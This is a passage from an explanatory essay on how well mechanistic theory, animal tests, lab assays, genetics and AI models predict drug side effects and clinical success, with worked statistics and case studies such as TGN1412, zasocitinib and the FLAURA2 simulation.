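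To connect proteins with side effects, the team looked for pairs that occurred together unusually often. For example, 45 drugs that act on the enzyme COX-1 cause upper abdominal pain, 2.3 times the number expected by chance (about 19). Of the 151 newly confirmed bindings, 82 had at least one statistical link to a side effect the drug was already known to cause.

The researchers tested one of these links in human blood. Chlorotrianisene, a synthetic estrogen, often causes stomach pain, and the program had correctly predicted that it binds COX-1, an enzyme that aspirin also blocks. In blood from six volunteers, chlorotrianisene reduced platelet clumping about as much as a known COX-1 blocker did. This explains the stomach pain well, but doctors had known about the pain for years. UCSF's press release, *Computer Model Successfully Predicts Drug Side Effects*, overstated what the study showed,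 since the study never predicted an unknown side effect and then found it in patients.

The links between proteins and side effects, on which step 4 depends, are often weak as well. Sutherland and colleagues collected these links from three reviews that safety researchers use, and tested whether drugs that were more potent on a protein were more likely to cause the side effect. Of the 719 links they could test, 33% were statistically significant, 3% were marginal and 64% had no significant support. Support was stronger for some proteins, including one adrenaline receptor (all 15 links) and a receptor whose blockade causes dry mouth and blurred vision (30 of 34).

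The 64% figure does not mean that most of the published links are false, because for about 90% of the unsupported ones, the data had features that made a significant result unlikely, such as too few drugs with a strong effect on the protein. Only 45 links failed even though the data should have been good enough to confirm them. But a company that drops a promising drug because of one of the other unsupported links is still acting on an unproven claim.

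Sutherland and colleagues searched for new links among more than half a million possible pairs and found 1,992 that passed a very strict test. Chance alone would have produced about one. Many of the pairs may still be misleading, because drugs that act on one protein often act on others too, and because the patients were already ill. For example, one protein was strongly linked to the worsening of cancer, but the drugs that block it are cancer drugs, so the people who take them have cancers that may get worse anyway.

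### Predicting harm from similar drugs

Researchers at the FDA tried predicting a drug's side effects from the records of similar drugs, without considering the proteins' causal role. *Predicting potential adverse events using safety data from marketed drugs* (Daluwatte, Schotland et al., 2020) compared each of 54 drugs approved between 2008 and 2013 with older drugs that acted on at least one of the same targets. A machine-learning model used the older drugs' side effects, chemical similarity to the new drug and time on the market to predict which of 135 serious harms would appear on the new drug's label.

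The model predicted 53 of the harms well and 56 poorly. The other 26 were too rare among the new drugs to model. It did best on harms with a well-understood connection to a drug target, such as serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of serotonin activity. It did poorly on others, such as bleeding, infections and hallucinations. It also did poorly on QT prolongation, a disturbance of heart rhythm, probably because drugs usually cause it through a protein other than their intended target.

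It is generous to say that the model predicted all 53 harms well. The researchers repeatedly trained it on 44 drugs and tested it on the other ten, and they counted a harm as well predicted if the most common result was that every alarm was correct. With only ten drugs in each test, an uncommon harm may produce only one alarm. For jaundice, one of the 53, the median share of correct alarms was half, and the model typically missed most of the drugs that cause it.

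In a harder test, the model predicted only 13% of the warnings that the FDA added after approval. By 2017, the FDA had issued 32% of the new warnings the model predicted, and it may have issued a few of the others since. By accepting weaker signals, the researchers could have predicted 43% of the new warnings, but then only 13% of the predictions would have been right. As the researchers propose, such predictions could help the FDA decide what to watch for, but a doctor could not use them to conclude that a drug is safe.

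### The hERG channel and heart rhythm

Prediction has worked best for torsades de pointes, a very fast heart rhythm that can kill. After each beat, the heart's muscle cells reset by letting potassium out through a channel called hERG. A drug that blocks this channel slows the reset, which lengthens the *QT interval* on an electrocardiogram and occasionally sets off torsades.

*Advancing Torsades de pointes risk prediction* dates the turning point to 1990, when doctors learned from patients that terfenadine, a popular hay fever drug, could cause torsades. The liver normally converts terfenadine into a harmless product almost at once, but some other medicines prevent this, so the drug builds up in the blood. Between 1997 and 2001, at least four drugs left the market because of torsades, according to *25 Years of Cardiac Ion Channel QSAR*, and researchers traced the problem to hERG.

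Since 2005, international guidelines have told companies to test new drugs on the hERG channel and in animals, and to measure the QT interval in people. *FDA's insights* (Ji, Johannesen and Garnett, 2025) reports that no drug has left the US market because of torsades since the FDA adopted the guidelines. Companies have also become better at designing molecules that avoid the channel. But human QT studies were part of the same reform, so the lack of withdrawals can't be credited to laboratory prediction alone.

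The human studies found many effects that laboratory tests had missed. Valentin, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges of Predicting Drug-Induced QTc Prolongation in Humans*, discuss 150 drugs that companies submitted to the FDA between 2006 and 2012. Of these, 43 lengthened the QT interval in people. For 28 of the 43, no laboratory or animal test had given a warning at up to 30 times the relevant concentration in human blood. Many of these drugs had incomplete test results, and half of them lengthened the interval by less than 10 milliseconds, which is not considered dangerous in healthy people. Three lengthened it by 20 milliseconds or more.

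At the 30-fold margin, the hERG test had a *sensitivity* of 50%, meaning that it flagged half of the drugs that lengthened the interval. Its *specificity* was 92%, meaning that it cleared 92% of those that did not. This sounds fairly reassuring, but what an alarm means also depends on how common the harm is. Suppose that a test has 50% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and that 50 of 1,000 compounds, or 5%, are harmful:

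| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Harmless | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Of the 120 alarms, 25 (21%) are correct. A company that drops every flagged compound will lose 95 harmless ones to avoid 25 harmful ones, and will unknowingly keep another 25 harmful ones. If 29% of the compounds were harmful, as in the FDA's set, 67% of the same test's alarms would be correct. A 21% chance of harm may be a sensible reason to drop a compound early in a project, when chemists can easily switch to another, but it would be a poor reason to take an effective drug away from patients.

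*25 years of applying the 3Rs principles in safety pharmacology* describes hERG testing as highly sensitive but prone to flagging safe drugs. This looks like the opposite of the earlier account because the two use different outcomes: this one concerns torsades rather than small changes in the QT interval. Nearly all drugs that cause torsades block hERG, so the test rarely misses them, but many drugs that block hERG never cause torsades. Small QT changes also have other causes, so the test misses more of them.

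The blood pressure drug verapamil, for example, blocks hERG strongly but does not cause torsades, because it also blocks a calcium channel and the two effects offset each other. A prediction based on hERG alone would have been wrong. Since 2013 an international project has been testing drugs on several heart channels and combining the results in computer models of the heart cell. This approach also starts from mechanisms, but it includes more of the pathways that matter. It suits the heart cell better than most of the body, because a few channels account for much of the cell's rhythm and researchers can measure each of them.

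### What animals can and cannot rule out

Giving a drug to a rat or a dog is an empirical test, and it includes pathways that nobody has listed. But it measures the effect only in that animal, and researchers have to infer the effect in people. *Six decades of evidence* cites two well-known attempts to check this inference. In the first, animal studies had shown 71% of the harms that drugs later caused in people. Rodent studies alone had shown 43%, and studies in other animals alone had shown 63%.

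The second, which covered 182 drugs, found a sensitivity of 48% and a specificity of 84%. Harms seen in animals also occurred in people 43% of the time, and harms not seen in animals were absent in people 86% of the time. Together, these figures imply that the harms occurred in people in only about 20% of cases, so always predicting "no harm" would have been right about 80% of the time. A clean animal study therefore improved the odds only modestly, though some researchers have taken the 86% figure to mean that it is strong evidence of safety.

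An animal test that finds no harm is even less reassuring when harms are common. *Pre-clinical animal models are poor predictors of human toxicities* compares animal results with early trials of cancer drugs, which doctors often give at the highest dose patients can tolerate. When a harm did not appear in mice, rats, dogs or monkeys, it was also absent in people only 50% to 57% of the time at the median.

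In *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans*, Liu and Fan (2026) of Johnson & Johnson avoid this dependence on how common a harm is by using *likelihood ratios*. A positive likelihood ratio is how much a finding in animals multiplies the odds of the same harm in people. Liu and Fan calculated these ratios from records of 7,565 drugs. For ordinary small-molecule drugs, the ratio was about 16 for neutropenia, a shortage of certain white blood cells. If the estimated chance that a drug causes neutropenia was 5% before the animal study, a positive result would raise it to about 46%. For the vague category "hepatotoxicity", or liver damage, the ratio was only 2.2, which would raise a 5% chance to about 10%.

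For most harms, a clean animal result barely changed the odds of harm in people. The records may make clean results look less informative than they are, because a harm that nobody looked for in the animals counts as absent. They may also make positive results look too informative, because Liu and Fan had to assume that harms missing from both the animal and human records had not occurred. But the earlier study of 182 drugs suggests a similar pattern, in which a positive result tripled the odds of harm and a clean one reduced them by about a third.

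No study of this kind can include the drugs that companies abandoned because they harmed animals in tests. Some of those drugs would have injured people, and others might have been safe. *Six decades of evidence* points out that nobody knows how many there were of each.

The antibody TGN1412 shows that a drug can appear safe in animals and still severely harm people. It activates immune cells called T cells by binding CD28, a protein on their surface. Its makers hoped to treat diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis by mainly activating the T cells that restrain the immune system, as the antibody seemed to do in rats. Monkeys tolerated large doses, and the part of CD28 that the antibody binds is the same in monkeys and humans. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received a dose 500 times smaller, relative to body weight, than one that had not harmed the monkeys. Within hours, their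 immune systems released large amounts of inflammatory signals and their organs began to fail. All six survived after intensive care.

Researchers later found that some of the T cells that release these signals carry CD28 in humans but not in the monkeys. The harm therefore came through the intended target, and the molecular comparison was accurate but incomplete. A more cautious use of theory might have prevented the harm. The first dose was enough to occupy roughly 90% of the volunteers' CD28. Because the drug was designed to activate immune cells, calculating this beforehand would have given the researchers a strong reason to start much lower. The trial's staff also dosed the volunteers minutes apart, so they could not learn from the first volunteer's reaction before treating the others.

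### Liver chips and newer computer models

As regulators begin to move away from animal tests, human cells are an obvious alternative. A *liver chip* is a small device that holds several types of human liver cell in tiny channels, with fluid flowing past them as blood would. In 2022 researchers at Emulate, a company that makes the chips, reported a test on 27 drugs whose effects on patients' livers were already known. The chips detected 87% of the harmful drugs, including some that had seemed safe in animal tests, and did not flag any of the harmless drugs as harmful.

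If these figures held for new drugs, the chips would be much better than the test in the worked example. But most of the 27 drugs were harmful, so there is little evidence about false alarms. Even if the chips raised no false alarms on ten harmless drugs, their true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). A liver chip also can't show what a drug does to the heart. It may miss an injury that depends on the rest of the immune system or on a gene that the cells' donors did not have.

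Computer models are cheaper than chips, and researchers have worked on them for decades. In 2014, LaBute, Zhang and colleagues simulated how 906 drugs would fit into 409 proteins and used the results to predict ten broad groups of side effects (*Adverse Drug Reaction Prediction Using Scores Produced by Large-Scale Drug-Protein Target Docking*). Given one drug that caused a type of harm and one that did not, the model ranked them correctly 60% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper also describes an earlier simulation that accounted for torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure, but only after the trial had revealed it.

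Much of the difficulty in predicting side effects comes from the data. Owl Posting's *A primer on why computational predictive toxicology is hard* describes a widely used set of clinical results with only 1,478 molecules, each labeled only as toxic or not. A model trained on these labels cannot distinguish a drug that poisons the eye's cells from one that provokes the immune system to attack them, although doctors might be able to manage the immune reaction with another drug. The labels also leave out differences between patients. Some people break down certain drugs very slowly because of their genes, so the same dose of a molecule can be toxic for one person and harmless for another.

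Recent work has made the most progress on hERG, where the measurements are good. *CardioGenAI* is a machine-learning system for redesigning drugs so that they block the channel less. It classifies 504 of 1,692 FDA-approved drugs, or 30%, as hERG blockers. Many of those drugs were in its training data, so this doesn't test its accuracy, but it does show how many useful medicines a simple ban on hERG blockers might have excluded. Telling safe blockers from dangerous ones by their structure is harder, and *Arrhythmia risk predictions from molecular simulations of cardiac ion channel-drug interactions* reports that there is no reliable method yet. The paper's own approach is to simulate how drugs bind to three heart channels, then classify the risk with machine learning. Its predictions were accurate for multiple drugs, though drugs that nobody has yet given to patients would be a stronger test.

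Liu and Fan built ToxAgents, a system of language-model agents that searches their records and regulatory guidelines to answer questions about a drug's safety. They checked whether its answers matched the ones experts expected and stayed consistent when they reworded the questions. Those checks are reasonable for an assistant, but they do not measure how well it predicts harm from a new drug. A more capable language model would probably make better use of the same records, but it would still lack the human results that nobody has collected.

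### Harms too rare for a trial to find

Testing a drug on people before it goes on sale can also miss rare side effects. Suppose 3,000 patients take a drug in trials and none has a certain severe reaction. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the probability of seeing no cases is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the trials cannot confidently rule out that rate. If a million people then take the drug, about 1,000 could have the reaction. In general, seeing no cases among n patients is compatible with a rate of up to about 3/n.

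A small increase in a common problem is much harder to notice than an unusual reaction, which can arouse suspicion after a single case. If 10 in 1,000 people would have a heart attack during a trial anyway and the drug raises this to 11, researchers should expect about 33 heart attacks among 3,000 treated patients and 30 among 3,000 on a placebo. Chance alone typically shifts that difference of three by about eight.

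Trials also leave out many people who will eventually take the drug, including some who have other illnesses or take other medicines. Owl Posting recounts the case of sorivudine, an antiviral drug linked to 15 deaths within 40 days. Gut bacteria turned it into a substance that made certain cancer drugs far more toxic. A trial of any size would have missed this if none of its patients were taking those cancer drugs.

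Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of suspected side effects after approval. Daluwatte and colleagues note that the FDA received more than 1.8 million in 2017, including over 164,000 that concerned deaths. A report does not show that the drug was responsible, so someone has to decide which ones to investigate. A plausible mechanism is a good reason to investigate a report sooner. Theory can help here even when its predictions are usually wrong, because checking a false lead in existing records does much less harm than missing a real side effect.

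Researchers took decades after carbamazepine's approval to find the gene variant that greatly raises the risk of Stevens-Johnson syndrome in people who take the drug. The FDA now recommends that doctors test for the variant before prescribing carbamazepine to patients whose ancestry makes them fairly likely to carry it. The test helps predict an individual patient's risk, but that prediction became possible only after many people had taken the drug and some had been badly hurt.

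## How well prediction picks drugs that work

After screening out the compounds most likely to hurt people, a company still has to find one that helps them. Companies usually register a trial before anyone knows the result, so we can count the failed predictions as well as the successful ones.

New drugs go through three phases of trials. Phase I mainly tests whether people can tolerate the drug. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether it helps patients, and Phase III tries to confirm the benefit in a larger group. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the following success rates for 2014–2023, using the records of Citeline, which tracks drug programs:

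| Stage | Programs that pass | Left from 1,000 that enter Phase I |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47% | 470 |
| Phase II | 28% | 132 |
| Phase III | 55% | 72 |
| Regulatory review | 92% | 67 |

Of drug programs that enter Phase I, 6.7% reach approval, compared with about 14% of those that enter Phase II. If a regulator skipped Phases II and III and approved every drug that passed Phase I, about six in seven of the drugs reaching patients would otherwise have dropped out before approval.

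Other counts give higher figures. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, followed 2,092 active ingredients at 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022. The average company won a first approval for 14.3% of its ingredients, with rates ranging from 8% at AbbVie to 23% at Amgen. Much of the difference from Citeline's figure probably comes from how an attempt is defined. If a company tests a drug against five diseases and wins approval for one, counting by drug gives one success in one attempt, while counting by drug and disease pair gives one in five. The second method more closely matches theory-based predictions, which are about whether a drug will help with a particular disease.

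### Wrong biology and business decisions

Some drug programs stop without failing a test. Norstella blames the falling success rates partly on harder biology and partly on crowding. When several companies pursue the same idea, those whose drug will be neither the first nor the best often give up, so their quitting isn't evidence of whether the drug works.

Business decisions would have to be very common to explain most of the failures in Phase II. Of every 100 programs that enter Phase II, 72 stop there. If a quarter of those 72 stopped for business reasons, excluding them leaves 82 programs, of which 28, or 34%, passed. That rate would reach 50% only if 44 of the 72 had stopped for business reasons. Business reasons also overlap with poor drug performance, since a company is more likely to lose interest in a market when its own drug has produced mediocre results.

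The fall in Phase I is harder to interpret. More than 75% of programs passed Phase I in 2006–08, but fewer than 40% did in the most recent years. Drugs have probably not become that much more dangerous. Norstella attributes part of the fall to companies measuring surrogate outcomes earlier and dropping drugs that lack the expected biological effect. In those cases, companies are detecting wrong predictions earlier rather than making more of them.

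A drug can also fail to help patients even when the theory of the disease is right. The physician and biotechnology writer David Shaywitz points out in *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) that too little of the drug may reach the tissue, its effect on the target may be too weak, or the trial may be badly run. Drug Discovery News' *Can virtual patients predict whether a drug will succeed* adds that researchers may choose the wrong patients, dose or outcome to measure. (It reports that the share of Phase II and III trials that ended early rose from 11% to 23% between 2013 and 2023.) The cause of the failure matters a great deal to a researcher deciding whether to try the same target again, but less to a doctor who would like to skip the trial, because the doctor needs every step to be right, from the target to the dose.

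### What a better decision tool is worth

Jack Scannell, an economist of drug research, thinks companies have paid too much attention to how many candidates they can test and too little to how good the tests are. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) treats drug discovery as a search for a few good candidates among very many bad ones. A *decision tool* is anything that scores candidates, such as a laboratory test, a computer model, a mouse experiment or an experienced chemist's hunch. Its *predictive validity* is the correlation between candidates' scores and their real benefit in people.

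The mathematics is short. Let Y be a candidate's score and B its benefit, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they are jointly normal with correlation r, then

B = rY + √(1 − r²) Z,

where Z is noise that has an average of zero and is independent of the score. A candidate with score y therefore has an expected benefit of ry. If a company tests N candidates and picks the one with the highest score, the expected benefit is r × E[max of N], where E[max of N] is the average value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. This gives the following expected benefits, in standard deviations:

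| Candidates tested | Average top score | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 1.32 | 2.19 | 2.63 |

With 1,000 candidates, raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the expected benefit from 1.62 to 1.94. This is slightly better than testing 10,000 candidates with the old tool, which increases it to 1.93. The expected benefit is r times the expected top score, and the top score rises very slowly as more candidates are tested. Adding candidates helps more when the screen is small, so a company with 100 candidates and a tool with an r of 0.5 would do better to test 1,000 than to raise r to 0.6.

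Scannell and Bosley instead measured the share of chosen candidates that work. Suppose one candidate in 100 works and the company picks those that score in the top thousandth. At a correlation (r) of 0.5, about 23% of its picks work, and at 0.6 about 35% do. Keeping r at 0.5 but picking only the top ten-thousandth from a larger screen also gives about 35%. Across much of the range they studied, raising r by 0.1 helped more than screening ten times as many candidates. When r was very low, testing more candidates hardly helped.

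The same example shows why a good ranking cannot replace a trial. At a correlation of r = 0.6, about two-thirds of the picks don't work, even though each one outscored 99.9% of the candidates. The correlation would have to be about 0.9 for 93% of the picks to work.

Scannell, Bosley and colleagues report in *Predictive validity in drug discovery* that antibiotic researchers around 1930, who tested a few hundred compounds in living animals, were more productive than companies that screened about ten million compounds against chosen bacterial targets around 2000. The formula shows how this could happen. The best of 300 compounds at r = 0.6 has an expected benefit of 1.73, while the best of ten million at r = 0.3 has 1.59. These correlations are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

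The argument's main weakness is that a tool's predictive validity is hard to measure. Researchers would have to give people a representative sample of drug candidates, including those the tool scored badly, and no ethics committee would allow it. Even distinguishing a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence would take hundreds of candidates. So the model shows that small differences in validity could matter enormously, but not how much they have mattered in any real company.

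Scannell and Bosley use the model to explain why the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, although many of the tools became thousands of times faster. They suggest that the best tests fall out of use because they succeed. Good animal models of stomach acid led to good drugs for it, which left little reason to look for more. Poor models, such as many of the cell lines used in cancer research, did not lead to cures and so stayed in use. This explanation is plausible, though it would be hard to test without the missing correlations.

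Adding a second test can make a company's choice of drugs worse if the test's results agree closely with the first test's but are only weakly related to benefit in people. Biologists often gain confidence in a mechanistic theory when a drug does what they expect in one laboratory test after another. If all the tests share the same wrong assumption about the disease, their agreement gives the theory very little support.

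Predictive validity also does not depend on whether a tool contains a theory. Companies could not realistically develop drugs that attack the hepatitis C virus directly until researchers invented the replicon, a piece of viral RNA that copies itself in laboratory cells. This new way of testing compounds made a large difference because compounds that worked in those cells tended to work in patients.

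### Genetic support

Human genetics is the best-documented way to improve the odds of picking a drug that works. Some people inherit a variant that makes a protein more or less active. If they get a disease more or less often than other people, the protein probably plays some part in causing it. A drug that acts on this protein has *genetic support* for that disease.

*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) compared 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease against 81,939 known links between genes and traits. About 7% of the pairings had genetic support. Among pairings that reached Phase I, those with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as the others to lead to a marketed drug. The advantage was greatest in Phases II and III, which test whether drugs work, and smallest in Phase I, which mostly tests safety. We should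 expect this pattern if genetic evidence helps predict whether a drug will work.

The ratio rose to 3.7 when the evidence came from *Mendelian* diseases, which a fault in a single gene can cause. In common diseases, researchers often find a stretch of DNA associated with the disease without being sure which gene it affects, and the ratio was higher when they were more confident about the gene. The size of the genetic effect made no clear difference. A drug can have a large effect even when the variant's effect is small, because the variant may change a protein only slightly while the drug can block it almost completely.

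Even with a ratio of 2.6, most genetically supported drugs fail. If 10% of unsupported programs succeed, 26% of supported ones do, so a health service that adopted the supported drugs without trials would be wrong roughly three times in four. Pelacarsen, for example, did not prevent heart attacks despite unusually good genetic support.

It is unclear whether companies would get the full benefit by choosing targets this way, because in most of the cases Minikel and colleagues counted, geneticists found the link after the drug program had begun. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* concluded from earlier studies with the same limitation that the future gain was unclear. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, had partly addressed this by checking whether genetic evidence predicted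 later successes. It did for Mendelian diseases, so the case for using genetic evidence to choose targets is strongest there.

Starting from a gene and looking for a drug is much less likely to succeed. In type 2 diabetes, 4 of the 19 genes with Mendelian evidence were already targets of marketed drugs. Of the 862 genes that large population studies had linked to the disease, only three others were. Some of the rest may still become targets, since programs that began from genetic evidence took an average of 13 years to go from the discovery to a first trial. But for now, genetics is more useful for choosing between targets that companies are already considering than for producing a list of targets that will work.

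Not all of this success should be credited to theory. Some people inherit genetic variants that change the protein, and geneticists measure the effects, including those through unknown pathways.

### Predicting what a cell will do

Researchers want to predict by computer how a cell responds to changes in its genes, so that they could try out millions of changes without laboratory experiments. Several groups have trained deep-learning programs to do this, some on data from millions of cells. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven such programs with methods that need only simple arithmetic.

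Their main test used leukemia cells in which other researchers had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs of genes. For each change, those researchers had measured the activity of about 19,000 genes. The programs could learn from all the single changes and half of the pairs, and then had to predict the results for the other 62 pairs. The simplest serious competitor, the *additive baseline*, predicts that

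ŷ = y(A) + y(B) − y(0),

where y(A) and y(B) are the measurements after changing gene A or gene B alone, and y(0) is the measurement in unchanged cells. The measurements are logarithms, so adding them means multiplying the effects. If changing A doubles the activity of some third gene and changing B quadruples it, the baseline predicts that changing both will increase it eightfold. It assumes that A and B never interact, and it learns nothing from the pairs.

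Every deep-learning program made larger errors than this formula. The formula misses interactions by definition, but none of the programs spotted them better than a baseline that always predicts no change from the unaltered cells.

Interactions were also fairly rare. Of 124,000 measurements, 5,035, or about 4%, differed from the sum of the separate effects by more than chance could explain. When two changes each pushed a gene's activity in the same direction, combining them never pushed it in the opposite direction. This counts somewhat against the argument that effects in complex systems cannot be derived, since adding the separate effects gave roughly the right answer in most cases. However, somebody had first measured each gene's effect separately, and these were cancer cells in a dish rather than patients.

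The effects of changing a gene are harder to predict when nobody has changed that gene before, because there are no measured effects to add up. For these genes, an even cruder baseline ignored which gene had changed and predicted the average result of all the changes in the training data. No deep-learning program consistently beat it. The most accurate method was a simple linear model that used data from gene-changing experiments in a different kind of cell. Training on huge collections of undisturbed cells helped only slightly, as Gelens and colleagues' criticism of whole-cell models would lead us to expect.

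Defenders of the programs reply that the comparison measured accuracy badly. *Diversity by Design* (2025), by Mejia, Miller and colleagues, most of whom worked at the company Shift Bioscience, identifies two faults. One is that most genes barely respond to any given change, so an average over all genes hides the few that matter. Suppose a change moves 10 genes out of 1,000 by one unit each. A program that predicts no change at all has a mean squared error of 0.01. Another program that gets those ten exactly right but is off by 0.15 on each of the others has an error of 0.022, more than twice as large, although it is the only one that found the effect.

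The other fault is in the comparison with undisturbed cells. If all the altered cells differ from the undisturbed ones in some shared way, perhaps because of how the experimenters handled them, a prediction of the average altered cell will correlate well with every result. A program can therefore score highly without using any information about the particular gene.

*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* applied this criticism to 14 datasets and 13 measures of accuracy. It first tested whether each measure could distinguish predictions known to be good from those known to be uninformative. On the measures that could, the deep-learning programs beat the average, the "no change" prediction and the linear models.

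This reply is convincing about the cruder baselines, and it probably explains much of the result for genes that nobody had changed before. It is a weaker defense of the programs on pairs of genes, because even on the better measures they beat addition only in some cases. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had also tried scoring only the genes that changed most, and addition still did better.

Later work has not settled the dispute. Sun, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, found that copying the answer from the most similar known genes worked as well as methods based on large language models. They also showed that testing on the selected data researchers often use can easily make a program look more accurate than it is. A simple majority vote for each gene was right 62% to 80% of the time on those data, but its accuracy fell sharply on the full data. *Representation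 learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, says that "the jury is still out". Most of the programs that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, so their failures are weak evidence about what newer ones can do.

### Designing a molecule and choosing a target

Computers have done better at finding drugs that act on a chosen mechanism. Daphne Koller, who runs the drug company insitro, divides drug discovery into three steps, which Shaywitz summarizes: finding the mechanism behind a disease, finding a drug that acts on it, and finding the patients the drug will help. She thinks most of the visible progress from AI has been in the second step, so companies are getting good at designing drugs but often target the wrong mechanism.

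The psoriasis drug zasocitinib shows how much patients can benefit from a molecule designed to fit its target well. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on inflammatory signals in the skin. According to IntuitionLabs, the companies Nimbus and Schrödinger designed it starting around 2016, using physics to calculate how small changes to a molecule would affect how tightly it binds. In a trial against deucravacitinib, an older drug with the same target, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on the older drug. In *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (2026), the trial's lead investigator, Linda Stein Gold, attributes the difference to how selectively each drug blocks TYK2 and how long the blockade lasts. The FDA expects to decide on approval in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide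 on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

The calculations behind zasocitinib relied on physics rather than on patterns in past data, so people argue about whether it counts as an AI drug, but this makes it a better example of what theory can do. Calculating from known laws helped to produce a molecule that did much better in patients than its rival. But the designers only had to predict how a molecule would bind to a protein, a problem in which researchers know the equations and can check each answer in the laboratory within days. They did not have to predict that blocking TYK2 would help people with psoriasis, because, as IntuitionLabs notes, the target was already validated.

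Rentosertib is a harder test of prediction because Insilico Medicine used AI both to pick its target and to design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, by blocking a protein called TNIK, which no drug on the market targeted. IntuitionLabs reports that in a small Phase II trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 milliliters more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result is encouraging, but a short trial with few patients can easily exaggerate a benefit, and patients care more about whether they live longer. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received the drug in a Phase III trial that will include 320 people. If the trial succeeds, it will be much better evidence than zasocitinib that a computer can find a useful drug target.

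Some results have been disappointing. In 2024 the company Recursion reported on a mid-stage trial of a drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) says the drug was safe but showed little evidence of working.

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs (2026). It is too early to judge the technology by this, though skeptics sometimes do. Zasocitinib will have taken about eleven years to get from the first calculations to the FDA's decision, so even an excellent drug designed with the tools of 2024 would probably still be in trials.

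A better reason for caution is that most of the effort has gone into designing molecules, which was not the main obstacle. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review that Andreas Bender led and Shaywitz co-wrote, calls the evidence of clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited". Databases already list more than a million molecules that act on some biological target, but only a few thousand drugs are on the market. In the review's model of drug development, raising success rates around Phase II helps more than equal improvements elsewhere. At the success rates Citeline reports, 1,000 programs entering Phase I would produce 67 approved drugs. If better targets raised the Phase II pass rate from 28% to 40% and nothing else changed, they would produce 95. Designing the same molecules twice as fast would produce the same 67 somewhat sooner, though a company could use the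 savings to start more programs.

Companies seem to know how uncertain new targets are. About a quarter of the drug-target pairings in development in 2024 involved just 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. Concentrating on so few targets is fairly reasonable, because earlier trials predict success much better than theory does.

### Forecasting the result of a Phase III trial

A few groups have tried to predict trial results by simulating the disease in virtual patients. The best-known attempt was for FLAURA2, a Phase III trial in people whose lung cancer depends on the growth-signal receptor EGFR. The trial compared osimertinib, a drug that blocks EGFR, given alone or with chemotherapy.

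A team led by the lung specialist Michaël Duruisseaux used a mechanistic model from the company Novadiscovery. The model represents how the tumor grows and how drugs act on it. As Outsourcing-Pharma's *Novadiscovery trial simulation predicts close phase 3 results for AstraZeneca* (2023) describes, the team drew on public data from earlier trials of osimertinib and created 5,000 virtual patients who resembled 30 real ones from the first stage of FLAURA2. Novadiscovery says the team posted its forecast on X three days before AstraZeneca's researchers presented the results:

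| | Forecast | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard ratio (rate of progression with chemotherapy, relative to osimertinib alone) | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Median months without progression, osimertinib alone | 17.3 | 16.7 |
| Median months without progression, with chemotherapy | 25.9 | 25.5 |

The forecast was impressively close. Unlike most simulations, it also came before the detailed results. The scientific account of it is a 2025 conference poster, *Prospective validation of an EGFR-Mutated NSCLC mechanistic computational disease model*, and most other descriptions come from the company or repeat its figures.

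The forecast was easier to make than it sounds, because AstraZeneca had announced in May 2023, about four months earlier, that adding chemotherapy worked. Only the size of the effect remained to be predicted, and two earlier trials gave a good basis for guessing it. They had added chemotherapy to gefitinib, an older EGFR blocker, and found hazard ratios of about 0.5. The simulation came closer to the actual result than a guess of 0.5 would have, but its 95% range of 0.49 to 0.74 included that guess. The team also forecast the time until the cancer progressed, whereas the trial counted deaths as well.

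Novadiscovery's *New demonstration of the predictive potential of an in silico clinical trial* reports a second successful forecast, for a lung cancer trial called MARIPOSA. The team shared this forecast privately with the French branch of the drug's maker a week before the results came out. This is weaker evidence than the public forecast, because the maker had already announced that the trial had met its main goal and the French branch was a partner in the project.

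Other simulations are harder to judge. *Generating realistic virtual populations for in silico clinical trials* describes an attempt to predict a multiple myeloma trial as if its data were not yet available, but the results had been public since 2019. Even if modelers leave the data out of a simulation, knowing the trial's outcome could still influence the assumptions they choose.

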